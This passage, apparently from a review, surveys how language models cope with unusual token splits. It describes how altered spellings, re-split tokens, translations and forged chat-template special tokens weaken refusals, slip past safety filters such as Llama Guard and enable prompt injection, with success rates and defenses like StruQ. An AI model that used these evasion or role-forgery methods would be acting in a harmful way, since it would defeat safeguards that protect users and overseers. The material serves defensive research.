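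Yet the base models could evidently read the text. Two tests on the Llama 3.1 8B models separated reading from writing. The first gave a model a word split into single characters and asked it to repeat the word, correcting any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. The second showed a model a misspelled word with canonical tokenization and the correct spelling split into single characters, then asked which contained a misspelling. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

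So both models recognize the word but can barely distinguish an unusual split from a spelling mistake. This makes sense because in the ordinary text they trained on, a familiar word in small pieces usually is a misspelling, like "lowets" in the toy example. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it follows apparent misspellings with more misspellings. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently even when the request is badly written.

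To test this explanation, Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama 3.2 base model on requests and answers, changing one part of the training at a time, and gave it prompts split into single characters. After the normal training, 79% of the words it wrote were common English words. It still handled these prompts when it also learned to predict the requests, as in pretraining, and when plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels replaced the usual chat markers.

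Two other changes removed the tolerance. Without any marker between request and answer, the share of common words fell to 7%. When the researchers kept the markers but discarded the requests, cut each answer in two and had the model continue the first half, the share was 18%. The model therefore needs both a real change of speaker and a marker that shows where it happens. These results support the imitation account well, but they come from one small model and one training set, and they measure the fluency of the answers, not their correctness.

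Pretraining also contributes to a model's tolerance of randomly split text. Jain and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B throughout its training on programming problems with randomly split prompts. Its success rate rose gradually during pretraining, then jumped at supervised fine-tuning. Its success rate on prompts split the standard way rose at the same points and stayed higher throughout, so some of the apparent growth in tolerance is growth in programming ability.

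Jain and colleagues also compared the model's internal numbers for the two versions of a prompt. During pretraining, the differences shrank in most layers, but the average difference grew in the last one. The model learned to process the two versions more similarly, but not identically. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models rebuild whole words internally from single characters, which is one possible mechanism.

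### Tolerance varies by language

Nearly all of this evidence is in English, though Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 lost only 2 to 4 points on two Chinese benchmarks when the text was split into single characters. In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi published a much broader test, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, which covered three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows the average share of its score each model lost.

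| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

In Zheng and colleagues' English tests, the same Llama model lost 12.3% with random splits and 20.6% with single characters, about half as much. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that models are less tolerant of altered splits in languages whose words break into more tokens. Part of their evidence comes from comparing questions within the same language. In English, models were more likely to answer a question incorrectly after random splitting if it had more tokens per word, but the estimated effect was about one-eighth as large in Basque. Languages with many tokens per word also tend to have less training text, and the study can't separate the two possible causes.

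The pattern also fails when a tokenizer already cuts text almost into single characters. Qwen3's tokenizer does this to Gujarati, so a typical sentence has only about 13 possible splits, compared with about 10^60 for Gemma 3's tokenizer. Random splitting lowered Qwen3's score on Gujarati science questions only from 54.3% to 52.6%, mainly because there was little left to split. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main results for this reason.

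Random splits make the input longer, which might by itself explain the losses. To check, Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits about as long as the canonical one. They report that the losses largely persisted, but on the science questions in 24 languages, more than half of the loss disappeared. Average accuracy there fell from 78.3% to 75.5% with splits at most 5% longer, and to 71.8% with unrestricted random splits. This doesn't prove that length caused the losses, because a split that adds few tokens also leaves most of the canonical ones unchanged.

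The proposed remedy is to fine-tune on several splits of the same text. Ghosh and Jyothi trained a model on 1,116 English science questions, each repeated up to 30 times. In the best version, every ten copies included one with the canonical split, one split into single characters, and eight with random splits of increasing length. The table shows accuracy averaged over all the languages.

| Training | Canonical test | Random splits | Single characters |
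|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| 30 copies with varied splits | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% |

English training improved results across languages but hardly made the model more tolerant of random splits. With them, it lost 8.5% of its accuracy before the training and 8.6% afterwards. Most of the improvement came from repetition, since 30 identical canonical copies produced well over half of it in every column.

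### Training on random splits

Training on varied splits predates today's chatbots. Kudo's Unigram method was designed partly for this purpose, and in 2020 Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita introduced *BPE-dropout*, which varies the splits BPE produces. The tokenizer skips some merges at random each time it processes a text, so the same sentence may be split differently the next time. If it skips e + s in "lowest", it can't build "est" either, and the word becomes low + e + s + t. The vocabulary stays the same, and developers turn the skipping off after training.

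Developers have typically used BPE-dropout only in fine-tuning, after pretraining on canonical text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026) compared this with using it in both stages and not using it at all, on small BERT models in six languages. Using it in both stages usually gave the best results. With little fine-tuning data, using it only in fine-tuning could be worse than not using it at all. A model pretrained on one split per word may need more fine-tuning examples to benefit from other splits.

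BPE-dropout is also hard to control. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, applied it 50,000 times to a 15-word phrase. When it skipped half the merges, it added an average of 22 splits, but individual runs added between 6 and 44.

StochasTok, the method from Sims and colleagues that repeatedly breaks a random token in two, lets developers set the number of splits. But it favors some splits over others and can't reach all of them. "Revolution", for example, can be re + vol + ution. StochasTok never produces that sequence, because it would have to pass through "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore compared it with three alternatives:

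- StochasTok-uni keeps StochasTok's way of distributing splits among the tokens, but then chooses evenly among all the ways to cut each token into that many pieces.
- Uniform-k chooses evenly among all sequences for the whole text that are a set number of edits from the canonical one, including some with tokens that cross the original boundaries.
- Uniform chooses evenly among all possible sequences, which usually means many more splits.

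They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on Sims and colleagues' word games and tested it on canonical and random splits.

| Splits used in fine-tuning | Canonical test | Random test |
|---|---|---|
| None (canonical only) | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok, one split per ten tokens | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Uniform-k, one split per ten tokens | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| StochasTok, one split per token | 95.0% | 94.7% |
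| Uniform-k, one split per token | 94.8% | 97.6% |
| Uniform | 92.8% | 98.8% |

Some of these models did better on random splits than on canonical text, probably because smaller tokens make it easier to work with letters.

Random splits are a mild test, since an attacker would look for the most damaging one. To imitate such an attacker, Steger and colleagues started from the canonical sequence, tried all the sequences a few edits away, kept the one that most favored a wrong answer over the right one, and repeated the search from there. This reduced the accuracy of the canonically trained model from 94% to 6.1%, while a model trained with Uniform-k still scored 69.6%. Against stronger searches, training methods that could reach more splits gave better protection, but choosing more evenly among the same splits made no significant difference.

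Random splits gave a 50-million-parameter model only mild protection when used in pretraining alone. Adding them in fine-tuning helped much more. Steger and colleagues also tried putting ten solved examples with random splits into the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, without further training. Accuracy on randomly split word games rose from about 70% to 81%, but gains on six general benchmarks were under 5 points.

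Fine-tuning on random splits did little or no harm to performance on normal input, as the table shows, but pretraining on them made it worse. The small model's *perplexity* on canonical text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses between at each step, rose from 29.8 to 53.1. It had learned to write random splits as well as read them, so it gave less probability to the canonical tokens. Its accuracy on easy science questions fell from 37.8% to 33.0%. Developers can avoid this problem in fine-tuning by randomly splitting only the question and keeping the answer canonical.

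Steger and colleagues recommend random splits for fine-tuning in general, but their evidence comes only from small models fine-tuned on word games, where seeing letters is an advantage. Ghosh and Jyothi's larger model barely became more tolerant of different splits when it trained on science questions. However, they used about a ninth as many examples and a fortieth of the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Ghosh and Jyothi's training may have been too weak.

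### When unusual splits occur in practice

Models receive non-canonical splits when developers change a tokenizer after training, when software re-splits glitch tokens, or when an attacker who controls the token numbers tries to get past a model's refusals. Models also produce such splits themselves, which can interfere with their training.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable. Suppose the model writes "The" as two tokens, "T" and "he". If the software saves only the text, the trainer's tokenizer converts it into the single token "The", and training adjusts the probability of a token the model never chose. vLLM is a program for running language models. In October 2025, its *No More Retokenization Drift* gave this problem its name and announced an option that returns the exact token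 numbers.

Agents are more exposed to the problem because each thing they write becomes part of their next prompt. Restoring the original tokens afterwards doesn't fully solve it. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that if the model responded to a re-encoded prompt, the restored tokens are not the prompt it saw. *ProRL Agent* (2026), another training system, therefore keeps the token numbers from start to finish and tokenizes only new material, such as a tool's output. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* likewise advises developers to "never re-encode tokens you've decoded".

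Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much the mismatch matters. They computed a training step on a batch of eight answers, then computed it again after splitting some tokens in two, with the text and scores unchanged. For comparison, they computed a step on a different batch:

R = (average distance between the steps with and without splits) / (average distance between the steps on two different batches)

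R is each distance divided by the average size of the two steps, so R = 1 means that splitting the tokens changes a step as much as replacing all the answers would. For a small Qwen model learning to add three-digit numbers, splitting about one token in 25 gave R = 0.556. The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over training rather than cancel out.

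Dong and Qin prove that, in a simple model that stores its probabilities in tables, giving the re-encoded tokens more or less weight can't in general compensate for the change in encoding. Suppose the only possible texts are aa, ab, ba and bb, with ba and bb not equally likely, and the model takes one training step on ab. If each text is one token, all four probabilities come from one table, and the step changes the ratio of ba to bb. If each letter is a token, that ratio comes from a separate table for what follows b, which the step doesn't change. The two versions can therefore agree only if neither changes at all. Real networks share their parameters across contexts, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

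Mismatches are much rarer in practice than in these experiments. Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded answers from four models on addition and school math problems. Re-encoding changed up to 5.2% of the answers but no more than 0.08% of the tokens, while the lowest rate in their experiments was 3%. Most of the changes from re-encoding merged tokens instead of splitting them.

The effect on the finished model is still unclear. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on math problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with unsplit tokens did better in 14 pairs. Its average advantage across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval, −1.2 to 3.8, includes zero. Two models that differed only in the order of their training examples typically ended up about 10 points apart. Developers can already prevent the mismatch by saving the token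 numbers.

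## When safety training and safety filters miss re-encoded requests

A model may understand a harmful request that is spelled or split into tokens in an unusual way, but not refuse it. Models learn to refuse late in training, and from much less text than they learn to read from. A chatbot can therefore answer a re-encoded request that it would refuse in ordinary English, and a safety filter can miss the request for similar reasons.

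### More forms of input than safety training covers

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named the main explanation *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining uses a huge and varied body of text, from which a model learns to follow requests in many languages, spellings and codes. Safety training uses far less data, most of it in standard form. The model can therefore understand some harmful requests that it hasn't learned to refuse. Role-play jailbreaks mostly work differently, by creating a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse.

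Wei and colleagues tested three chatbots from spring 2023 on 32 harmful requests. Putting the requests into a standard text encoding raised the share that got a harmful answer from 3% to 34% for GPT-4 and from 0% to 38% for Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The share stayed at 3% for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo because it usually couldn't understand the encoded requests.

Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, because a larger model understands more forms of input, and safety training then has to cover those too. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter can't flag a request written in an encoding it can't decode.

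Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the models' weights or training data, so their evidence is indirect. Later work mostly accepts their explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats it, and Long, Peng and colleagues, in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, likewise report that refusals often fail outside the formats used in training. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it only a prominent hypothesis and says the exact reasons for the failures are poorly understood. One weakness of the hypothesis is that it fits almost any failure after the fact but doesn't predict which unfamiliar forms a model will refuse correctly.

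### Same characters, different split

A clean test of the idea is to change how a request splits into tokens without changing any of its characters. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, did this with three small open models from 2024: a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion and an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion. They scored each reply from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a full and relevant answer to the harmful request. On a standard set of 520 requests, changing only the split raised the average score from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo.

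Geh and colleagues explain this much as Wei and colleagues would. In their account, pretraining is so extensive that the model can understand a text even when it is split in ways the model has never received. The safety training that follows is brief, and its effect is concentrated around the canonical split. One of their smaller tests fits this account, though it used only one harmful request. As the splits of that request moved further from the canonical one, Llama's score first rose and then fell, presumably because the model stopped refusing before it stopped understanding.

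These results are weak evidence about current chatbots. The models were tiny by today's standards and didn't reason before answering. More importantly, the attack requires control over the token numbers. A service that accepts only text splits it into tokens itself, so its users can't try the attack. People who run an open model on their own computers can, but they can also weaken its refusals with some further training. The experiment is more useful as evidence about safety training, because the refusals weakened even though the words stayed exactly the same.

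### How altered spelling weakens refusals

Anyone can type an unusual spelling, so text-only access gives no protection against it. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025; revised April 2026) studied informal text that mixes Hindi and English in Latin letters and spells some words by sound. Many people write this way online, so such text appears in pretraining data, but safety training mostly uses standard spelling.

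Across 460 harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 6% in English to 63% in the altered text for Llama 3 8B, and from 10% to 50% for GPT-4o mini. At least 95% of both models' answers to the altered requests were relevant to the original question, so the models had clearly interpreted the altered text correctly. Both models date from 2024, but the problem also affects newer ones. Nano Banana Pro, an image generator based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, produced harmful images for about 43% of typed English requests and 67% of altered ones.

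Aswal and Jaiswal then examined the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B to find where the refusal gets lost. They first estimated how much each token contributed to a refusal. In English requests, the harmful words contributed strongly in the early layers, and some still did at layer 16. In the altered versions, the tokenizer split these words into harmless-looking pieces that contributed little.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fragmentation. Aswal and Jaiswal picked requests for which the respelling had made a large difference, and in their main example one of the harmful words appears in Hindi instead of misspelled English. The change of language could have reduced that word's influence.

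Next they trained simple classifiers called linear probes to tell harmful English requests from harmless ones, and applied them without retraining to altered text. On English, the probes were about 99% accurate in every layer. On altered text, their accuracy was no better than chance at the embeddings, rose to about 99% in layers 7 to 17, and fell back to chance from layer 24 on. The model's internal representations of the two versions therefore agree up to about the middle of the network and then diverge. Earlier research links the middle and later layers to refusals.

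To test whether this divergence matters, Aswal and Jaiswal froze the network up to layer 17 and trained the remaining layers to produce the same output for an altered request as for its English version. The training reduces the mismatch between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

mismatch = sum over all tokens of p(token | English) × ln[p(token | English) / p(token | altered)]

Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the model refuses the English request with probability 0.9 and the altered request with probability 0.2, the mismatch is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Raising the refusal probability for the altered request to 0.8 reduces the mismatch to about 0.04. The method needs no new examples of refusals because it uses the model's behavior in English as the target.

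| Training of the later layers | Harmful answers | Answers relevant to the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 94% |
| Match the internal representations | 40% | 42% |
| Match the outputs | 19% | 86% |
| Match both | 22% | 91% |

The table covers 521 altered requests. Matching the outputs removed more than half of the harmful answers. Matching only the internal representations hardly helped and made many answers irrelevant, even though the probes could then detect harm in altered text in the later layers too. So even when a probe detects harm in a layer, the model may not use that information to refuse.

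### Is tokenization the root cause?

Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that tokenization is the root cause of these failures, but much of their own evidence better fits the explanation that safety training contains too few examples of re-encoded text.

The output-matching repair left the tokenizer unchanged, so the altered words still broke into the same pieces, yet the model refused far more often. The probes also easily detected the difference between harmful and harmless requests in layers 7 to 17, which shows that this difference survived the fragmentation. The failure occurred in the later layers that turn recognition into a refusal.

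A third piece of evidence comes from an intermediate version of the requests, which mixed Hindi and English but kept the harmful words in standard English. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 34% of these, so about half of the rise from 6% to 63% came before the harmful words were misspelled. For Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, the mixed version raised the rate from 24% to 65%, and the misspellings then lowered it to 55%, probably because the model understood less. The fragmentation of harmful words therefore can't be the whole cause, though tokenization may still contribute in another way, because Hindi in Latin letters may itself split into unusual tokens.

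The work on random splits supports the same conclusion. Steger and colleagues made a model much more tolerant of unusual splits by changing its fine-tuning examples but not its vocabulary, though they measured accuracy, not refusals.

The best evidence for the tokenization explanation is Geh and colleagues' experiment, in which only the way the text was split into tokens changed. But safety training had never included those splits either, so a gap in training would predict the same result. Both explanations may be partly right. The tokenizer affects how much altering a word changes the model's input, and training determines whether the model handles that change.

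An experiment could separate the effect of the tokenizer from the effect of the safety examples by training four models that differ only in those two ways. Two would use an ordinary BPE tokenizer, and two would read bytes, so that a misspelling changes only a few bytes of a word. One model in each pair would be trained on standard safety examples, and the other on the same number of examples, some with altered spelling. All four would then be tested on misspellings that appear in none of the examples.

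| Input | Safety examples | Prediction if fragmentation is the cause | Prediction if missing examples are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE tokens | Standard only | Often answers | Often answers |
| BPE tokens | Standard and altered | Still often answers | Mostly refuses |
| Bytes | Standard only | Mostly refuses | Often answers |
| Bytes | Standard and altered | Mostly refuses | Mostly refuses |

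Comparing the two middle rows can distinguish between the explanations only if all four models understand altered text equally well, because a model that can't read a request can't answer it.

In an easier test, researchers could use an existing model and keep the standard spelling of the harmful words, but split them into as many tokens as the misspellings produce. If refusals fell as far as they do with the misspellings, fragmentation would be enough to explain the effect. A much smaller drop would mean that the unfamiliar spelling itself matters more.

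### Other languages, pictures and speech

Words in languages with little training text usually break into more tokens, and these languages also get fewer safety examples. As with accuracy, this makes it hard to tell which of the two causes a safety failure. Controlling how words are split doesn't help, because the canonical split is already fragmented.

Translation can weaken refusals even in models with extensive safety training. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, by Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, reports such weaknesses and describes the underlying problem as models' failure to treat inputs with the same meaning the same way.

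For reasoning models, the examples of reasoning used in safety training may be part of the problem. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* points out that these models reason in the language of the prompt. If all the examples are in English, the model learns to apply its rules in English but has to apply them in Swahili when the prompt is in Swahili. Translating the reasoning as well as the prompts should reduce this mismatch, and may also help in English by showing the model the same rules in several forms. The post offers this as an interpretation of its results, not as proof.

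Words in a picture or a recording differ more from typed text than any misspelling does. They reach the model as image patches, spectrogram frames or audio tokens, so they don't use the embeddings that the typed words would use. A model that has learned to refuse typed requests has to recognize the same meaning from different embeddings. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies the idea of mismatched generalization to models that accept images, and Broomfield and colleagues also found weaknesses involving several images. By the same reasoning, speech should have a similar gap, but we can't infer its size from results on text and images.

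A service can transcribe the words in a picture or recording and run the transcript through a text filter, but transcription errors change the spelling of the words the filter checks. The service also has to transcribe the version of the picture that the model receives, because resizing can reveal instructions that were invisible at full size.

### When the filter and the model get different tokens

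A safety filter often has its own tokenizer, which can split a harmful word into unfamiliar pieces even when the chatbot it protects understands the word. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that random sequences of 20 tokens for a filter based on Microsoft's DeBERTa became about 35 tokens for Meta's Llama Guard, another filter. The difference would probably be smaller for ordinary text.

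Aswal and Jaiswal found that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 61% of their harmful requests in English but only 7% of the altered versions, while GPT-4o mini understood nearly all of the altered versions. The way the filter tokenizes text may explain part of this drop, as may a lack of similar text in its training data.

Sharing a tokenizer doesn't fully solve the problem. Geh and colleagues tested Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma on the same splits they had given the chat models. Llama Guard, which has Llama 3's tokenizer, missed 3% of the 520 requests with the canonical split and 16% with the altered one. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 53% to 63%, but its larger problem was that it missed over half of the requests even with the canonical split.

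The type of tokenizer also seems to matter. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) tested nine filters for the security company HiddenLayer, one of each tokenizer type for each of three tasks. The table shows how many messages that a filter had previously caught got past it after small spelling changes, and what happened when a Unigram tokenizer split the text first.

| Task | WordPiece | WordPiece, Unigram first | BPE | BPE, Unigram first | Unigram |
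|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 12% | 0.2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Spam | 79% | 30% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 76% | 23% | 25% | 19% | 0% |

In WordPiece, one odd letter can shift every token boundary after it. In BPE, the odd letter can merge with a neighbor early and block the later merges that would have built the word. Unigram picks the most probable split, which often keeps the familiar part of the word as one token.

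The nine filters differ in their networks and training as well as their tokenizers, so comparing the WordPiece, BPE and Unigram columns can't show that the tokenizer is responsible. The results with a Unigram tokenizer in front are better evidence, because only the tokens changed and the filter stayed the same. The attack's average success rate over the six WordPiece and BPE filters fell from 33% to 13%. Apparently how text is split into tokens can matter a great deal to a small filter, even if a large chat model mostly recovers from a changed split.

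A filter can score perfectly against these changes and still miss most unaltered attacks. The Unigram filter for prompt injections caught only 36% of the original messages. Schulz and colleagues also cite another researcher's attack that specifically targets Unigram filters, although its altered messages are often hard for the chatbot to understand too.

A filter's reliability may also depend on how it produces its verdict. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, which writes out its verdict, became unreliable when inserted symbols broke words into smaller tokens. It also reports that its own filter, which uses the probabilities a model gives to certain tokens, remained reliable.

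Different tokenizers can be useful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* describes running two filters and treating disagreement between them as a warning sign. Attacks tuned to one filter transferred poorly to a filter from another family. The difference in tokenizers might be the reason, but the study didn't test this.

### Cleaning up the input

Unicode normalization would help a filter read styled letters, but it erases distinctions that a chatbot needs, so a service can normalize a copy for the filter and give the chatbot the original. The filter should check the original as well, or it will again be checking different text from what the chatbot receives. Normalization does nothing about lookalike letters or misspellings. We also can't tell from the accuracy gains measured for chat models how many more harmful requests a filter would catch.

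Re-encoding means converting incoming tokens back to text and tokenizing it again. It takes almost no compute and always restores the canonical split. Geh and colleagues warn that it can lose information because different tokens sometimes stand for the same string. They counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2's vocabulary and 309,862 in Llama 3's. This loss could matter to someone who needs exact control over the tokens, but an altered split still doesn't survive re-encoding.

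Developers of agents are advised never to re-encode what a model has written. A system can follow this advice by keeping the model's own tokens and re-encoding only material from outside. Re-encoding doesn't help with misspellings or translations, which are already in canonical form.

A related defense checks several ways of splitting the same text into tokens. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) describes a version that uses BPE-dropout to skip a random 20% of the merges. Geh and colleagues note that these defenses were not designed to stop attacks that work through tokenization. Giving random splits to the chatbot itself could backfire, because they lower its accuracy and, in a small test by Geh and colleagues, weakened its refusals. It seems safer to give the extra splits only to the filter, though each one requires another run of the filter and adds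 another chance of a false alarm.

Other filters flag text that seems unusual. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting characters per token, because a tokenizer cuts disguised text into many short pieces. With the toy tokenizer, "lowest" has 6/2 = 3 characters per token and the typo "lowets" has 6/4 = 1.5. The calculation takes very little compute, but ordinary text in many languages also has a low ratio. With GPT-2's tokenizer, a threshold chosen for English would flag a lot of harmless Farsi.

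Filters that flag high-perplexity text have the same weakness. Aswal and Jaiswal measured an average perplexity of 420 for their altered harmful requests and 440 for harmless requests in the same style, compared with 23 and 26 in English. Any threshold low enough to block the harmful requests would also block most harmless requests written in that style.

### Broader safety training and output filters

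Cleaning up the input can't cover every form a capable model can interpret, so the model's own refusals have to generalize better. Output matching is one way to do this, but it makes some answers less relevant. Aswal and Jaiswal tested it on only one model and one kind of altered text, and it requires developers to know in advance which forms to include.

Training against known attacks can easily be too narrow. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one of their other attacks worked. The training also led Claude to refuse a harmless request in the same role-play format.

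*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a more general approach, which OpenAI used for its o1 reasoning model. OpenAI first generated example answers with the relevant safety rules in the prompt, so that the model's reasoning referred to them. It then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the examples, which taught it to recall the rules without being shown them. Further training rewarded answers that followed the rules.

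OpenAI published a sample in which o1 decodes a request written in a simple cipher, recognizes in its reasoning that the request breaks the rules, and refuses. Decoding helps for the same reason that spelling out a word helps with counting letters, because it turns the input into ordinary tokens, to which the model's safety training applies. OpenAI reports that the method generalizes well to unfamiliar situations but gives no figures for encoded requests. The reasoning also makes every answer slower and more expensive.

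Filtering the output avoids much of the encoding problem. Models usually answer in canonical tokens even when the request is split into unusual ones, so the filter receives text similar to its training data. Output filtering fails if the reply is in a form the filter can't decode. The service also has to check each reply before the user sees it, which delays the response.

In one of Aswal and Jaiswal's tests of image generators, a separate filter made up for lost refusals. They sent typed requests for harmful images to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, whose outputs pass through a content filter. When they changed the requests from English to altered text, the model refused 23 instead of 34, while the filter blocked 53 instead of 39.

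## Special tokens that mark who is speaking

Developers reserve a few entries in a chatbot's vocabulary to mark structure, such as the start of a user's turn. These *special tokens* don't stand for ordinary text. They matter for safety because they help a chatbot distinguish between its developer's rules, its user's requests and the contents of a web page.

### How a conversation becomes one sequence

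A *chat template* is the rule for joining the messages of a conversation with special tokens between them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes harmony, the chat template that OpenAI published for its open gpt-oss models. The models' tokenizer extends GPT-4o's with the special tokens that harmony uses, and has 201,088 tokens in total.

If a user asks "What is 2 + 2?", the software writes a start marker, the word "user", a message marker, the question and an end marker. It then writes another start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. The model might produce a channel marker, the word "analysis", a message marker, some brief reasoning and an end marker. It then opens a second message with the word "final" instead of "analysis", writes "2 + 2 = 4" and finishes with a return marker. The software shows the user only the "final" message.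 According to the cloud company Modal, another marker signals that the model is calling a tool.

Real conversations usually begin with a system message, which gives facts such as the current date, and a developer message with the application's instructions. Text that tools return, such as the contents of a web page, has its own role.

The role names "user" and "assistant" are ordinary words that work as labels only because they follow a start marker. Anyone who can insert a real start marker can therefore insert a message that appears to come from any role.

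The gpt-oss models are supposed to give system messages the highest priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. Nothing in the network's design enforces this order. OpenAI collected examples of conflicting messages and trained the models to follow the one with higher priority. The models learned this from conversations in which special tokens marked every message, so whose instructions they follow depends partly on those tokens. (The same markers help instruction-tuned models cope with unusually split text.)

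### When ordinary text becomes a marker

Each special token can be written as a short string, which developers can use in a template. If an attacker puts that string on a web page, the tokenizer may turn it into the real marker. The rest of the page then looks like a new message from someone with more authority. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, cite an earlier test in which imitating a model's template raised the success rate of prompt injection against agents from 5% to 32%.

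A service can prevent this by encoding the string as ordinary tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen3, the start marker's 12 characters can be encoded as one special token or six ordinary ones. Both look the same in a log that records only text, so software that converts a conversation to text and tokenizes it again can accidentally turn the six ordinary tokens into a real marker.

Zhan and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by giving models the same forged messages in both encodings. Ordinary tokens make the prompt longer, so the researchers lengthened the other version by splitting some unrelated words:

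gap = attack success with special tokens (same length) − attack success with ordinary tokens

The gap was 39 to 66 percentage points for Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS 36B. For Qwen3 8B it was only 8 points, because while reasoning the model detected the forged message from its characters. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the gap grew to 50 points.

Most of the effect comes from the special token's embedding. The average of the ordinary tokens' embeddings didn't reproduce the effect, but in Llama 3.1 the embedding of the most similar ordinary token did. A search found ordinary tokens that can substitute for special tokens in three of the four model families, so keeping special tokens out of untrusted text doesn't stop every forgery.

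The usual protection also misses some tokens. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option to encode special tokens that appear in a text as ordinary text, but it covers only the tokens that the tokenizer's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. In 33 of them, the option missed the tokens that mark tool output. Agents receive web pages and other untrusted text as tool output.

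Cleaning methods designed for web pages offer poor protection against injected role markers. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested Handlebars, a popular program for filling in templates. By default, it rewrites characters that are dangerous in web pages, including angle brackets. This breaks up markers made with angle brackets but not those made with colons or hash signs. The cleaning lowered the rate at which GPT-4o mini followed injected instructions to abandon its task from 68% to 54%, and GPT-4.1 mini's rate from 96% to 94%. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none with or without the cleaning, so the choice of model mattered much more than the cleaning against these simple attacks.

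### Running a model with the wrong template

Accidental template errors can also cause trouble. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss won't work correctly without the harmony format. A user reported, in a post titled *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, that the template supplied with gpt-oss-120b differed from the published format, mostly in how it handled tools.

Using the wrong template can weaken a model's refusals, because models learn to refuse in conversations that use the right one. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that adding one character to the end of the template could reliably make models give unsafe answers. Developers often documented their templates poorly. Of the study's eight open models, only four had papers describing the template, and only five came with a template file. *ChatBug* (2024) found similar weaknesses. Training on altered templates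 reduced them but made the models much less useful.

A mismatch isn't always harmful, though. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) describes a Llama 2 chat model that became less safe after further training on math problems. Using a different template after that training often reduced the loss of safety, perhaps because the model had partly tied its new behavior to the training template.

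### StruQ: special tokens plus training

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving a model its instructions and data as two separate inputs. Its software marks each part with new special tokens and deletes the written forms of those tokens from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because one pass can create a new copy of the forbidden string. For example, deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab". The new tokens start with the embeddings of similar ordinary words, because fine-tuning was too short to train them from scratch.

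The researchers then fine-tuned two base models on ordinary requests, leaving half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, whenever an example came with data, they added a second instruction to the data, sometimes after a fake reply. The correct answer was always a reply to the original request alone. The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded.

| Type of injection | Llama 7B | Llama 7B with StruQ | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with StruQ |
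|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reply in the model's own format | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Written by people for a contest | 52% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Refined by another AI model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
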